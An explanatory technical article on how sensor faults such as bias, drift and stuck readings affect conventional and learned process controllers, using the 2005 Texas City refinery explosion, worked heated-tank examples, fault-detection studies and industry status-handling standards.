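# Sensor faults and recalibration in learned process controllers

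## What does a controller see when a sensor goes wrong?

Controllers in refineries, chemical plants and water treatment works use sensor readings of temperature, pressure, level, flow and composition to adjust valves, pumps and blowers. A sensor fault is an error in one of these readings, which occurs when an instrument drifts, sticks, drops out or is wrongly calibrated. To recalibrate the instrument, a technician adjusts it against a known reference, which removes the error but changes the reading abruptly. Some plants now leave part of the control to learned controllers, which get their rules, or their model of the plant, from data or from training in a simulator. A learned controller gets information about the plant only through these readings, so its response to a wrong one depends on what its training covered.

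A well-documented wrong reading comes from BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. People, not a learned controller, read the instrument and acted on it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the crew was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours while the valve that should have drained it was closed. A single level transmitter covered about 5 feet near the bottom, and its reading fell as the tower filled.

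| Time | Reading (% of span) | Level that the reading implied | True level, calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid ran over the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and escaped through a vent stack. The vapor exploded at 1:20.

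The transmitter's parts still moved as designed. It held a displacer, a body hanging in the liquid, and converted the buoyant force on that body into a level. Buoyancy depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth, and the calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower served another process with a different feed. In shop tests after the accident, a fully covered displacer gave a reading of 100% at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The liquid at the base of the tower had reached about 300°F when the tower overflowed, and its specific gravity at that temperature was about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 0.78, which is the 78% on the operator's screen. Once liquid covered the displacer, the reading depended only on density, so it fell as the crew heated the tower, even if the level rose.

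The control board operator believed the decline because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate backup alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but its worn mechanism had jammed, and he took the lack of an alarm as confirmation. The transmitter's own high alarm, set at 72%, had been active since the night shift, but operators routinely filled past it during startups, so he learned nothing new from it. Other readings contradicted the level. One screen showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower, and another showed 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also false, but even taken at face value, the two numbers meant that the tower was gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day.

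The startup procedure called for the drain valve to run in automatic, holding the level at 50%. Every reading that morning was above 50%, so an ordinary controller using the same false readings would have opened the valve. The accident required both the wrong reading and a human decision to keep the valve shut.

### Readings, loops and archives

Control engineers keep the two columns of that table apart. The true value, x, is the real state of the process, and the reading, y, is the number that the instrument delivers. A controller tries to hold a reading at a chosen set point, r, by moving a manipulated variable, u, such as a valve opening. The quantity that it tries to hold, here a level, is the controlled variable. The standard feedback controller is the PI (proportional-integral) controller:

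u = K · (e + (1/T) ∫ e dt), with e = r − y

K and T are tuning constants. The present error e moves the valve at once, and the accumulated sum keeps moving it until the error is zero. The formula does not include the true value x. For example, suppose a heated tank has a steady temperature of x = 20 + 1.2u, in °C, where u is the opening of the heating valve in percent. A set point of 80 °C then requires u = 50%.

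Plants often use model predictive control (MPC) where many variables interact. At each step, an MPC program uses a model to predict the plant's behavior, chooses the moves that best meet its targets and limits, and carries out the first one. It then repeats the process with new readings. The control loops, alarms and operator screens run on a distributed control system (DCS), which stores each signal under a name called a tag (the Texas City transmitter was LT-5100). A database called a historian archives the readings, usually in compressed form. Engineers who build learned controllers draw much of their data from these archives, including the faulty readings.

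### Where the learned part sits

*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) divides data-driven control in the process industries into reinforcement learning and methods in which trained models feed a mathematical optimizer. In some designs, the learned part sits a level higher and only chooses set points. The heated tank shows how the three differ.

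A policy is a trained function that takes in readings, such as a temperature, and outputs actions, such as a valve opening of 50%. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning in the 2019 preprint *Towards Self-Driving Processes*. At each step the policy picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. One neural network supplies the action, and a second estimates its long-run reward. The team showed the method only in simulation, but aimed to build a controller that keeps learning on the running process. A plant would have to compute the reward from readings too, so a biased sensor could corrupt the controller's training as well as its actions.

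When a trained model is used inside an optimizer, the model predicts the temperature that would follow from each candidate valve opening, and the optimizer searches for the opening whose prediction is closest to 80 °C. This is MPC, or a similar but slower method, with a trained model in place of one that an engineer derived or identified by conventional methods. Many such models combine data with physical equations. Lawrence and colleagues caution that purely data-driven models may not hold far outside their training conditions. A false reading can put a model's input outside those conditions even when the plant's state has not changed.

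A supervisory system leaves the valve to the PI controller and chooses only the set point, for example 80 °C, or 78 °C when that would save steam. A faulty thermometer can disrupt both the supervisory calculation and the PI loop, since both may use its reading.

Plants now run learned systems of at least some of these kinds, although the published accounts come mostly from the companies that build or operate them. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced in October that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, checked them, and connected them to the plant's existing DCS to keep its safety functions. Yokogawa reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, about 5% less power, and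 fewer manual interventions, with a detailed evaluation still under way. It says this class of controller can cope "to a certain extent" with situations that are new to it. The announcement includes no test with a faulty instrument, so it is unclear whether those situations include a drifting sensor.

The same algorithm has a longer record at a Japanese chemical plant. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials, the plant's owner, reported that it had controlled a distillation column for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a controller that moves two valves to balance a stable level, waste-heat recovery and product quality. The team trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its actions before the team moved toward autonomous operation. Yokogawa's *"A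 world's first" is now routine* adds that a revised version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Many plants use shutdowns to recalibrate instruments that technicians cannot reach during operation, so a controller may restart on readings that differ from those before the shutdown.

At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, operators review a model's recommendations before they change anything in the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes hybrid models, built from more than a million simulations, that recommend operating conditions within seconds at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The company's researchers associated a dashboard based on such a model with an average 6% cut in daily steam use in one distillation process after its introduction in late 2024. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the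 control system, which would remove the review in which an operator might notice that an input looks wrong.

### The faults, one formula each

For the heated tank at a true 80 °C, the common faults give the following readings before any controller has reacted to them.

| Fault | Formula | Reading at a true 80 °C | One physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | 83 °C, for b = 3 °C | A technician sets the zero wrongly |
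| Drift | y = x + ct | 83 °C after 60 days, for c = 0.05 °C a day | The metals of a thermocouple age in the heat |
| Gain error | y = ax | 76 °C, for a = 0.95 | The calibration assumes the wrong range or fluid |
| Stuck value | y = constant | 80 °C, and still 80 °C after the tank cools to 70 °C | A mechanism jams, or a data link keeps repeating its last number |
| Spike | y = x + s, briefly | 140 °C for one sample, for s = 60 °C | A loose terminal or electrical interference |
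| Missing | no y | none | A cable breaks, or an instrument loses power |

In the drift formula, t is the time since the last good calibration. Real faults combine these forms. The Texas City transmitter had both a gain error and a ceiling. Its reading was y = a · min(x, 100%), where x is the level in percent of span and a fell to 0.78 as the liquid heated. The outflow meter at the same tower showed 4,300 barrels a day just after the operator closed the valve, when little or nothing was flowing. A pure gain error gives zero at zero flow, so the meter had something close to a bias. The jammed backup alarm had a stuck-value fault in a sensor with only two states.

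Bias and gain error are hard to tell apart at a single operating point. A bias of −4 °C and a gain of 0.95 both turn 80 °C into 76 °C, and the readings differ only when the tank temperature changes. At a true 40 °C, the biased instrument reads 36 °C and the other reads 38 °C. Plants try to hold their temperatures steady, so months of archived data may never include such a change. Drift is similarly hard to distinguish from a fixed bias over a short period. The drifting thermometer in the table moves by 0.05 °C in a day, well within the noise of many industrial measurements. When a technician corrects it, the reading drops from 83 °C to 80 °C in one step, with no change in the tank.

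Errors also pass from one tag to another through calculation. Some qualities, such as a product's composition, are costly or slow to measure directly. A plant may buy an analyzer, an online instrument that measures composition, often in cycles of several minutes. Or it may use a soft sensor, a model that estimates the quality from easier measurements. Lawrence and colleagues consider soft sensing the most established use of machine learning in these industries. If a thermometer feeding the soft sensor is biased, the estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the model, and there may be nothing to check it against between laboratory samples.

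### When a fault is silent

Some sensor failures are easy to detect. Many transmitters send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a cut cable, which gives zero current, produces a value outside the valid range. Other instruments detect an internal failure and report it. In either case, the control system can mark the reading as bad with a status label that is passed along with the value.

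A silent fault leaves a reading that is in range, plausible for the plant at that moment, and labeled good. Bias, drift and gain error are often silent, and so is a stuck value while the plant is steady. A silent fault can become detectable when conditions change, as when the valve has moved but the stuck thermometer's reading has not. A spike to 140 °C is easy to reject in a tank of water at normal pressure, but a spike of 2 °C may look like an ordinary disturbance.

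By this definition, the fault in the Texas City level reading was silent even though an alarm was active, because the alarm concerned the level in the tower and gave no sign that the transmitter was wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operations staff had reported the transmitter as inaccurate before the startup, and that supervisors had put off the repair until afterwards. A controller that takes in only tags would have had no access to that warning, which existed in conversations and maintenance plans. It might have had one advantage over the board operator, since a program can compare inflow and outflow however the screens are laid out, but only if its designers had included both tags and its training had taught it to use the difference.

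An automatic loop can also stop a sensor error from showing in the reading. On the heated tank, a sensor with a 3 °C bias would read 83 °C only until the PI controller closed the valve far enough to bring the reading back to 80 °C.

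## Why can a wrong reading sit exactly on its set point?

A PI controller returns the reading to its set point, and the true value goes wherever it must for that to happen. Because the accumulated sum keeps moving the valve until the error is zero, the loop can settle only where y = r. With a bias, y = x + b, and putting r in place of y gives the true value at which the loop settles:

x = r − b

Suppose the thermometer on the heated tank starts to read 3 °C low (b = −3 °C), so the reading falls from 80 °C to 77 °C. With the tuning constant K at 2% per °C, the controller immediately opens the valve from 50% to 56%, then closes it partway as the tank warms. The loop settles with the reading at 80 °C and the tank at 83 °C, which requires a valve opening of (83 − 20)/1.2 = 52.5%. An operator who missed the brief dip would see a reading on target and no alarm.

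A slow drift does not even produce the dip. If the thermometer drifts upward by 0.05 °C a day, the controller closes the valve by about 0.04 percentage points a day, and after 60 days the tank is at 77 °C. With the other constant, T, at 10 minutes, the reading would stay within 0.0002 °C of the set point. A gain error also leaves the reading at the set point while the tank is at the wrong temperature. If the thermometer reads 0.95 of the true value, the tank settles at 84.2 °C. A stuck thermometer is different because its reading no longer responds to the valve. If it sticks at 79.5 °C, the error stays constant, and the growing sum eventually drives the valve fully open.

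MPC usually masks a bias too. Most MPC programs compare each prediction with the reading and add the difference to their later predictions. At a valve opening of 50%, the tank model predicts 80 °C and the faulty thermometer reads 77 °C, so the program subtracts 3 °C from its predictions and again chooses a valve opening of 52.5%. Replacing the engineer's model with a trained one does not change this arithmetic.

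### One valve position, several explanations

Inside the loop, the only lasting sign of the fault is the shift in u from 50% to 52.5%, and a change in feed water temperature could cause the same shift. The 20 in the tank formula is the temperature of the water entering the tank. If that temperature is a variable d, the reading becomes y = d + 1.2u + b. With y = 80 °C and u = 52.5%, the equation gives only the sum d + b = 17 °C. The thermometer could be accurate with feed water at 17 °C, or it could read 3 °C low with feed water at 20 °C.

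| Signal | Healthy tank | Thermometer reads 3 °C low | Feed water 3 °C colder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled temperature reading | 80 °C | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| True temperature | 80 °C | 83 °C | 80 °C |
| Valve opening | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Feed thermometer | 20 °C | 20 °C | 17 °C |
| Second thermometer in the tank | 80 °C | 83 °C | 80 °C |

Scale on the heating coil could move the valve to 52.5% as well, and in that case the feed thermometer would show nothing unusual.

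Ordinary disturbances also often move a valve while the reading stays at or returns to its set point. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and a distillation column with eight PI loops. When they warmed the cooling water by 3 K, the cooling-water valve opened from about 60% to 69%, while the column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar and then returned to its set point, even though the pressure sensor had no fault. An engineer who treated every unexplained valve movement of that size as a sensor fault would spend most of the time investigating ordinary disturbances such as changes in the weather.

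### Where the evidence goes

Telling these explanations apart requires a measurement from outside the loop. A second thermometer in the tank would read 83 °C, provided that it does not share the fault. Refineries often install such pairs. *Sensor Fault Detection with Bayesian Networks*, a conference paper, covers an industrial hydrocracker whose reactors carry 92 pairs of temperature sensors. A hydrocracker uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter products. Sixteen sensors exceeded the fault threshold of a 2 K difference, and 13 showed a growing difference. The paper also estimates that an offset of 5.5 K would waste 5.79 TJ a year in a small hydrocracker, or about 180 kW on average. A difference within a pair does not show which sensor is faulty, and two sensors a short distance apart in a reactor may differ for physical reasons even when both work.

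Laboratory samples can reveal a biased thermometer when temperature is a proxy for another quantity. For example, a distillation column's temperature loop often controls product composition, so a biased thermometer shows up hours later as an off-specification sample. A soft sensor that uses the same thermometer as an input does not provide this check.

Mass and energy balances can also catch the error if they use the faulty reading. In the heated tank, the steam now heats the water by 63 °C, but the two thermometers show a rise of only 60 °C. Errors in the steam and water flow meters could easily explain this 5% gap. At Texas City, the mass balance was off by nearly 16,000 barrels a day on an inflow of 20,000, a gap large enough to detect without statistics.

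A protective trip is the last thing that can reveal a wrong reading. One of the faults in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation makes the reactor pressure transmitter read 1.2 bar low. The set point is 3.0 bar, so by the formula above the loop would head for a true pressure of 4.2 bar. A trip at 4.0 bar stops the heating and opens the vents. The control system would then be reading 2.8 bar, so an operator would see a high-pressure trip while the display showed a pressure below the set point. The simulated trips act on the true state, but a real trip needs its own transmitter to do the same.

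### Cascades and supervisors

Many plants use cascades, in which an outer controller sets the set point of an inner one. Suppose that the tank's temperature controller sets the target steam flow, and a flow controller moves the valve to deliver it, with 2 kg/h of steam for each percent of opening. With no faults, keeping the tank at 80 °C takes 100 kg/h.

If the flow meter reads 5 kg/h low, the outer loop compensates by lowering the requested flow to 95 kg/h, so the true flow stays at 100 kg/h and the tank stays at 80 °C. Only the steam accounts are wrong. If instead the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the outer loop requests 105 kg/h, the inner loop delivers it, and the tank goes to 83 °C while both loops show zero error. If both instruments have these faults, the screen shows 80 °C and 100 kg/h, as in normal operation. The valve is at 52.5%, but few people check a valve position when every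 reading is normal.

A learned supervisor chooses the set points for the controller. If it receives only the temperature reading and the set point, it responds the same way to a healthy tank and a faulty one, because both give it the same inputs, 80 °C and 80 °C. More training cannot change that. If the thermometer reads 3 °C high and the supervisor lowers the set point to 78 °C to save steam, the tank settles at 75 °C.

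Adding valve openings to the inputs makes it possible, at least in principle, to tell the two cases apart. Vyas and Mercangöz did this in a simulation where a language model acts as supervisor. Their monitoring system takes 34 process measurements and the outputs of the eight PI controllers, so it can detect when a controller is compensating. In some configurations, a rule-based check also confirms that a loop's measurement has been verified before the supervisor may change its set point. Another configuration tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulated plant that starts from the true state, which would be unknown in a real plant with a faulty sensor. The supervisors with such checks prevented many shutdowns, but only one of the ten fault types was a sensor fault, so the totals are little evidence about masking.

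*Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to process analytics, also warns that feedback in closed loops changes the correlations in plant records and can reverse their sign. In the heated tank, the valve opens whenever cold feed water lowers the temperature, so wide openings would coincide with slightly low temperatures in an archive. A model fitted carelessly to that archive would predict that steam cools the tank, so it would be unreliable for checking whether a 52.5% valve opening is too wide for 80 °C.

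### Scores from the faulty sensor

Plant operators usually judge a controller by how closely it holds its set points and how much energy it uses. Similarly, *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) evaluates a building controller by its rate of temperature violations and its energy cost. A simulation can calculate violations from the true temperature, but operators of a running plant have only the sensor reading.

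A reward for the heated tank might subtract the squared temperature error and 0.1 points for each kg/h of steam, so a healthy tank at 80 °C would score −10.

| | Healthy | Reads 3 °C high | Reads 3 °C low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 °C | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| True temperature | 80 °C | 77 °C | 83 °C |
| Steam | 100 kg/h | 95 kg/h | 105 kg/h |
| Score from the reading | −10 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
| Score from the true temperature | −10 | −18.5 | −19.5 |

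When the thermometer reads high, the plant's own score improves while the tank runs 3 °C too cold. The metered 5% steam saving is real, because a colder tank needs less steam. Evonik's researchers associated a 6% steam cut with their dashboard. Before a plant credits a saving of that size to software, it needs a temperature check that does not depend on the thermometer in the control loop.

A controller that keeps learning on the plant has a worse problem, because it trains on a score computed from the faulty reading. A fixed bias does little harm beyond the offset itself, because no action changes it. At Texas City, however, once liquid covered the level transmitter's displacer, heating the tower lowered the reading. A policy trained to lower that reading would have been rewarded for adding heat, although only opening the drain would have lowered the level.

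Some evidence suggests that wrong readings often matter less than this. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated ventilation in 20 building zones and scored every controller on the true carbon dioxide level. He compared a controller that used drifting readings with one that received the true values. The two controllers chose different actions at 2.6% of the steps under normal drift and at 7% when he multiplied the drift by eight. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

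Saad Saoud's controller switches extra ventilation on or off at a threshold and does not accumulate error, and the drift in his study wanders above and below zero. Unneeded and missed interventions therefore nearly balanced. He notes that a persistent bias may do more damage and leaves it as the next experiment. Under such a bias, a PI loop holds the process off target day after day.

### Finding a biased sensor in a closed loop

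Someone who knows the load can estimate the true temperature from the valve position. With feed water at 20 °C, an opening of 52.5% implies a tank at 83 °C, so a reading of 80 °C implies a bias of −3 °C. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Hydrogen output depends on the electric current, so the controller holds the current at a set point. A faulty current sensor shifts the true current while the reading stays on target.

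In a settled loop, the ratio between the controller's output and the true current depends on the supply voltage, which the system measures. The method stores that ratio during healthy operation, rescales it as the voltage changes, and uses it to estimate the current from the controller's output. It compares this estimate with the reading to find the sensor's approximate bias, then subtracts that bias from the error that the controller acts on. In simulations with sensor errors of 2 A and −4 A, the true current returned to its set point. The correction works only after the loop has settled, and the team had not yet tried it on hardware. An aging electrolyzer could also change the stored ratio, and the method would probably treat that as a sensor fault.

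Plants and buildings have loads other than a single supply voltage, so other researchers train a model to predict what readings to expect. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) builds a virtual sensor for each of eight thermometers in a simulated air handling unit. Each virtual sensor is a model that predicts one thermometer's reading from the other signals. The unit mixes outdoor and return air, cools the mixture, and supplies it to five zones. The method uses a standard description of the building's equipment (BRICK) to automatically select each model's inputs, including valve and damper positions.

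Chahine and Noura trained the models on the first 80% of a fault-free year, using only occupied hours, and measured the models' normal prediction errors on the rest. They then scored each thermometer daily by how many standard deviations its average gap between reading and prediction was above normal. They counted a day as faulty if any thermometer scored above 3.

Researchers tested biases of ±2 °C and ±4 °C on the supply air thermometer. Its readings stayed in almost the same range because the controller moved the cooling valve to compensate. The correlation between supply and mixed air temperature went from −0.33 in the healthy unit to +0.96 at a bias of −4 °C. An energy balance on the mixed air did no better than chance at detecting the bias, because the equation does not include the faulty thermometer, which sits downstream.

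The virtual sensors flagged 83% of the days with a +2 °C bias, 98% of those with +4 °C and every day with either of the two negative biases. They raised no false alarms on fault-free days. Comparing each valve and damper command with its actual position distinguished sensor faults from stuck equipment. On a second system, a fan coil unit, the method separated healthy from faulty days perfectly. A standard statistical detector matched the virtual sensors on the first system but did clearly worse on the fan coil unit.

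Identifying the faulty instrument was harder. At ±4 °C the supply air thermometer had the highest score, but at ±2 °C the healthy mixed air thermometer next to it ranked first, so a technician would have checked the wrong one. Chahine and Noura tested only constant temperature biases in simulated data, without the noise and data gaps of a real building.

Studies on real equipment exist, but numbers from them are harder to find. *Sensor fault diagnosis and calibration based on voting mechanism for online application* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for diagnosing and correcting faulty sensors on a real building system. The method combines calibration against calculated values with time series prediction.

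Virtual sensors also need training data from a period when the real sensors were healthy, and masking makes it hard to confirm that they were. If the heated tank's thermometer had already been reading 3 °C low when training began, the model would learn to treat 80 °C at 52.5% as normal. It would raise no alarm until a technician corrected the thermometer.

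## What do conventional control systems do with a bad measurement?

Control systems test a reading at several points between the instrument and the valve, and engineers decide in advance what happens when it fails a test. Most of the tests are designed to detect broken instruments, so a thermometer that reads 3 °C low passes nearly all of them. For example, if the heated tank's transmitter covers 0 to 160 °C with a 4 to 20 mA signal, each milliamp represents 10 °C, and a true 80 °C produces 12 mA.

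### From current to status label

NAMUR, an international association of automation users in the process industries, publishes recommended limits for this current as NE 43. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, while a current of 3.6 mA or less, or of 21 mA or more, indicates a failure. Valid readings from the tank's transmitter therefore run from −2 to 165 °C.

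Many transmitters also test themselves and send a failure current when a test fails. Vaisala's refractometer, which measures concentration optically, lets users choose that current, for example 3.0 or 22 mA. The instrument sends the current after a short circuit or the loss of its sensor. If the output represents concentration, the instrument also sends it when there is no sample or when a coating covers the prism. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), a common failure signal is meant to let control systems react early and limit the effects of the fault.

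A bias of 3 °C changes the tank's signal by only 0.3 mA. A 12.3 mA signal could come from a tank at 83 °C or from a tank at 80 °C with a faulty thermometer. The false Texas City level of 78% would correspond to about 16.5 mA, well inside the valid band.

Digital instruments can report more than a measured value and a failure signal. A second NAMUR recommendation, NE 107, sorts their diagnostics into four categories. The severities and priorities below come from Endress+Hauser (2026), an instrument supplier.

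| Status signal | Meaning | Example | Severity and priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The output is invalid because of a malfunction | Damage to a flow meter's measuring tube | High, priority 1 |
| Function check | The output is invalid for now because of a test or maintenance | A calibration in progress | Low, priority 2 |
| Maintenance required | The device works but is near the end of its life | A pH sensor due for replacement | Low, priority 3 |
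| Out of specification | The device operates outside its permitted limits | Internal measurement drift | Medium, priority 4 |

The example of drift comes from Control's *Profound and Detailed*, which puts drift in the category with the lowest priority even though it is the fault closest to a silent one. An instrument can report drift only if it has an internal reference to compare itself with, and an ordinary thermocouple has none for the temperature of the tank. The function check signal, as ABB describes it, marks the output as invalid while a technician works on the instrument, but none of the four signals records afterwards that the reading has moved by 3 °C.

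Endress+Hauser also points out that many devices still send analog signals, which carry limited diagnostic detail. A warning about maintenance or drift may never leave such a device.

Inside the control system, each reading is labelled good, uncertain or bad. Many plants pass these labels between programs using OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, requires every receiving program to check the label before using a value and forbids the use of bad values. The foundation's *Data Access specific usage of Services* lists more detailed codes that give the reason for a label, such as a sensor failure, a suspected calibration fault or lost communication. When a value is bad, the server must send an empty value instead of a number.

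A value can be labeled good even if no instrument measured it. OPC UA has a code for a number that an operator typed in after disconnecting the input, and that code counts as good. Fieldbus, a digital network for field instruments, has standard software modules called blocks. According to Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Blocks Manual*, an operator can put the analog input block in manual and enter a fixed value, which the block labels good and separately marks as constant. Old values can also keep their labels. OPC UA has no code for a value that is merely stale, so the receiving program has to compare timestamps.

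### Checks on the number itself

A control system can also reject a reading because of its value. The simplest test is a range check. Emerson's blocks, for example, can be set to label a reading bad or uncertain when it goes beyond the sensor's limits. A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it, and a flatline check detects a signal that varies too little.

Suppose the tank cannot warm or cool by more than 1 °C a minute and engineers set the rate limit there. A one-sample spike to 140 °C would pass the range check but fail the rate check. The thermometer that drifts by 0.05 °C a day would pass both, since its drift is almost 29,000 times slower than the rate limit. When a technician corrects that drift after 60 days, the reading would jump by 3 °C in one step and fail the rate check, even though the new reading is correct.

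Emerson's manual describes software in the field device that can detect flatlines. It first learns a signal's normal mean and standard deviation, then raises an alarm if the signal becomes too variable or too quiet, or if its mean shifts. A related routine looks for plugged impulse lines, the thin tubes that connect some pressure transmitters to the process. A stuck thermometer would trigger the alarm for a quiet signal, provided its signal was noisy enough when healthy.

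Data transmission can remove that noise before the check runs. An OPC UA server can withhold an update until a value has changed by a set percentage of its range. At 1% of the tank's range, the threshold is 1.6 °C, so a healthy thermometer in a steady tank could appear stuck in the data a later program receives.

The alarm for a shifted mean is little help in detecting a faulty thermometer inside a control loop, because the controller holds the mean reading at 80 °C. Emerson's software can also monitor the valve, whose mean position would move from 50% to 52.5% if the thermometer began to read 3 °C low. However, colder feed water would trigger the same alarm.

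At Texas City, the level reading fell 15 percentage points in 108 minutes. It stayed in range, changed slowly and never went flat, so all three checks would have accepted it at ordinary settings.

### Hold, hand over or shut

A PI loop's formula has no usable input when its reading turns bad. In Emerson's block, a bad input switches the loop to manual, and the valve stays in place until someone moves it. Holding the last output works well for a short failure in a steady plant. On the heated tank, the valve would stay at 50% and the tank at 80 °C. If the feed water then became 5 °C colder, the tank would cool to 75 °C, and the failed thermometer would not show it.

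Engineers call this step down to a simpler mode "shedding". Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lets them choose separately what happens to the valve, the set point and the mode when a reading fails. The valve can hold its last position or move to a preset one. The loop can go to manual or keep its mode, and a latch can keep the response in force until someone resets it. Without a latch, a loose terminal might repeatedly switch the loop in and out of manual.

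The same failure can have different effects in two plants because vendors and engineers choose different defaults. Emerson's block leaves automatic mode whenever its input is bad. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes the same fallback for a transmitter with a built-in controller, but engineers must select it beforehand. The options in ManualsLib's *PID Controller FCM* include treating bad inputs as good and continuing normal control.

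Moving the valve to a safe position gives up production to protect equipment. When the set point sent to Emerson's output block, which drives the valve, turns bad, the block can wait for a configured time and then move the valve to a configured value. A fuel valve would usually be set to close. Closing the heated tank's steam valve would cool the tank to 20 °C, so too short a delay would turn a brief communication fault into a shutdown.

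A plant with a second instrument can switch to it, and a plant with three can use voting to choose a value. Some systems use an older value instead. Emerson's arithmetic block, which corrects measurements such as gas flow for temperature, keeps the last correction it calculated from a usable input. The plant still receives a flow figure, but the correction no longer follows changes in temperature.

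These protections can also act on a correct reading. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), a column by John Rezabek, describes a refinery heater that nearly burned during a startup. The heating value of its fuel gas was changing sharply, and the measured temperature rose past the top of the configured scale. The control system treated this as a possible instrument failure and switched the temperature loop to manual. The fuel valve stayed in its last position, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody in the busy control room noticed.

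Rezabek traces the problem to a default setting. Newer instruments label a reading uncertain once it exceeds the configured scale, even if the sensor can still measure accurately there. Control blocks then go to manual unless someone has ticked the option "use uncertain as good." He argues that many of the engineers who understood such settings have retired, and that the people who now maintain these systems may not know the option exists. He describes only one heater, in a single column, and doesn't count how often this happens.

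### Restarting without a jump

After a technician repairs the thermometer, the loop must resume control of the valve. Suppose an operator closed the heated tank's valve to 45% while the thermometer was out of service, so the tank cooled to 74 °C. Before the failure, the error was zero and the accumulated sum alone held the valve at 50%. If the loop restarted with that old sum, the 6 °C error would add 12 percentage points (K is 2% per °C), and the valve would jump from 45% to 62%.

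The usual remedy is bumpless transfer, which recalculates the sum so that the first automatic output equals the current valve position. Here the sum becomes 33%, because 33 + 12 = 45. The valve then opens from 45%, initially at 1.2 percentage points a minute.

Another option makes the set point follow the reading while the loop is in manual. The loop would restart with a set point of 74 °C and no error, and the operator would raise the set point to 80 °C at a suitable pace. In Emerson's block, the set point keeps its last value after the switch to automatic, so the tank would stay at 74 °C if the operator forgot to raise the set point. Rockwell Automation offers a similar option for failures of the output or the set point, but not for a failed reading, where the set point would copy an unreliable value.

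In a cascade, the inner loop must send the same information to the outer loop. If the inner steam-flow loop is in manual at 90 kg/h, its block sends that figure back to the temperature controller, which sets its own output to 90 kg/h. When the operator reconnects the two loops, the requested flow already matches the actual flow. Without that signal, the temperature controller would keep accumulating error while it had no control of the valve.

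### How predictive controllers drop variables

An MPC program with dozens of variables would rarely run if every bad reading switched it off. In a survey of commercial products based on vendor information collected from 1999 onward, Qin and Badgwell (2003) describe a program that reads a value and a status for every variable at each step, then determines which part of the plant it can still control. It normally controls a variable if the reading is good and the operator has enabled it. If the lower-level control loop behind a manipulated variable is switched off, the program treats that variable as a disturbance that it can measure but not move.

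The response to a failed reading depends on how engineers set up the controller. Three of the surveyed products, Aspen Technology's DMC-plus, Honeywell's RMPCT and Invensys's Connoisseur, separate critical from noncritical controlled variables. When a noncritical reading fails, DMC-plus and RMPCT keep running on the model's prediction for that variable, and RMPCT drops the variable from the optimization if the failure lasts too long. When a critical reading fails, DMC-plus and RMPCT switch off immediately.

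APMonitor's *CRITICAL* describes the optimization package's critical flag as a way to return control to the operator when an essential measurement fails. Variables are noncritical by default. Marking too few as critical lets the controller keep running without essential measurements, while marking too many makes it useless on a plant with unreliable analyzers.

Dropping a variable keeps the program running, but the program then solves a different problem. Suppose that an MPC program raises a unit's feed as far as its limits allow. The temperature limit permits 100 tonnes an hour. The pressure rises by 0.05 bar for each tonne an hour, and its limit of 4.5 bar permits 90, so the program settles at 90. If the pressure transmitter fails and the program drops the pressure limit along with the reading, the correct solution to the remaining problem is 100 tonnes an hour. The program raises the feed,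 and the pressure rises toward 5 bar with no working transmitter to show it.

Removing a variable can also leave a combination of variables that is hard to control. For example, two steam valves, A and B, might heat a vessel with two thermometers. Opening either valve by 1% raises the top temperature by 1 °C, but the bottom temperature rises by 1 °C with valve A and 1.05 °C with valve B. To raise the top by 1 °C and leave the bottom unchanged, a controller must open A by 21% and close B by 20%. A small measurement error therefore produces large valve movements, and control engineers call such a problem ill-conditioned.

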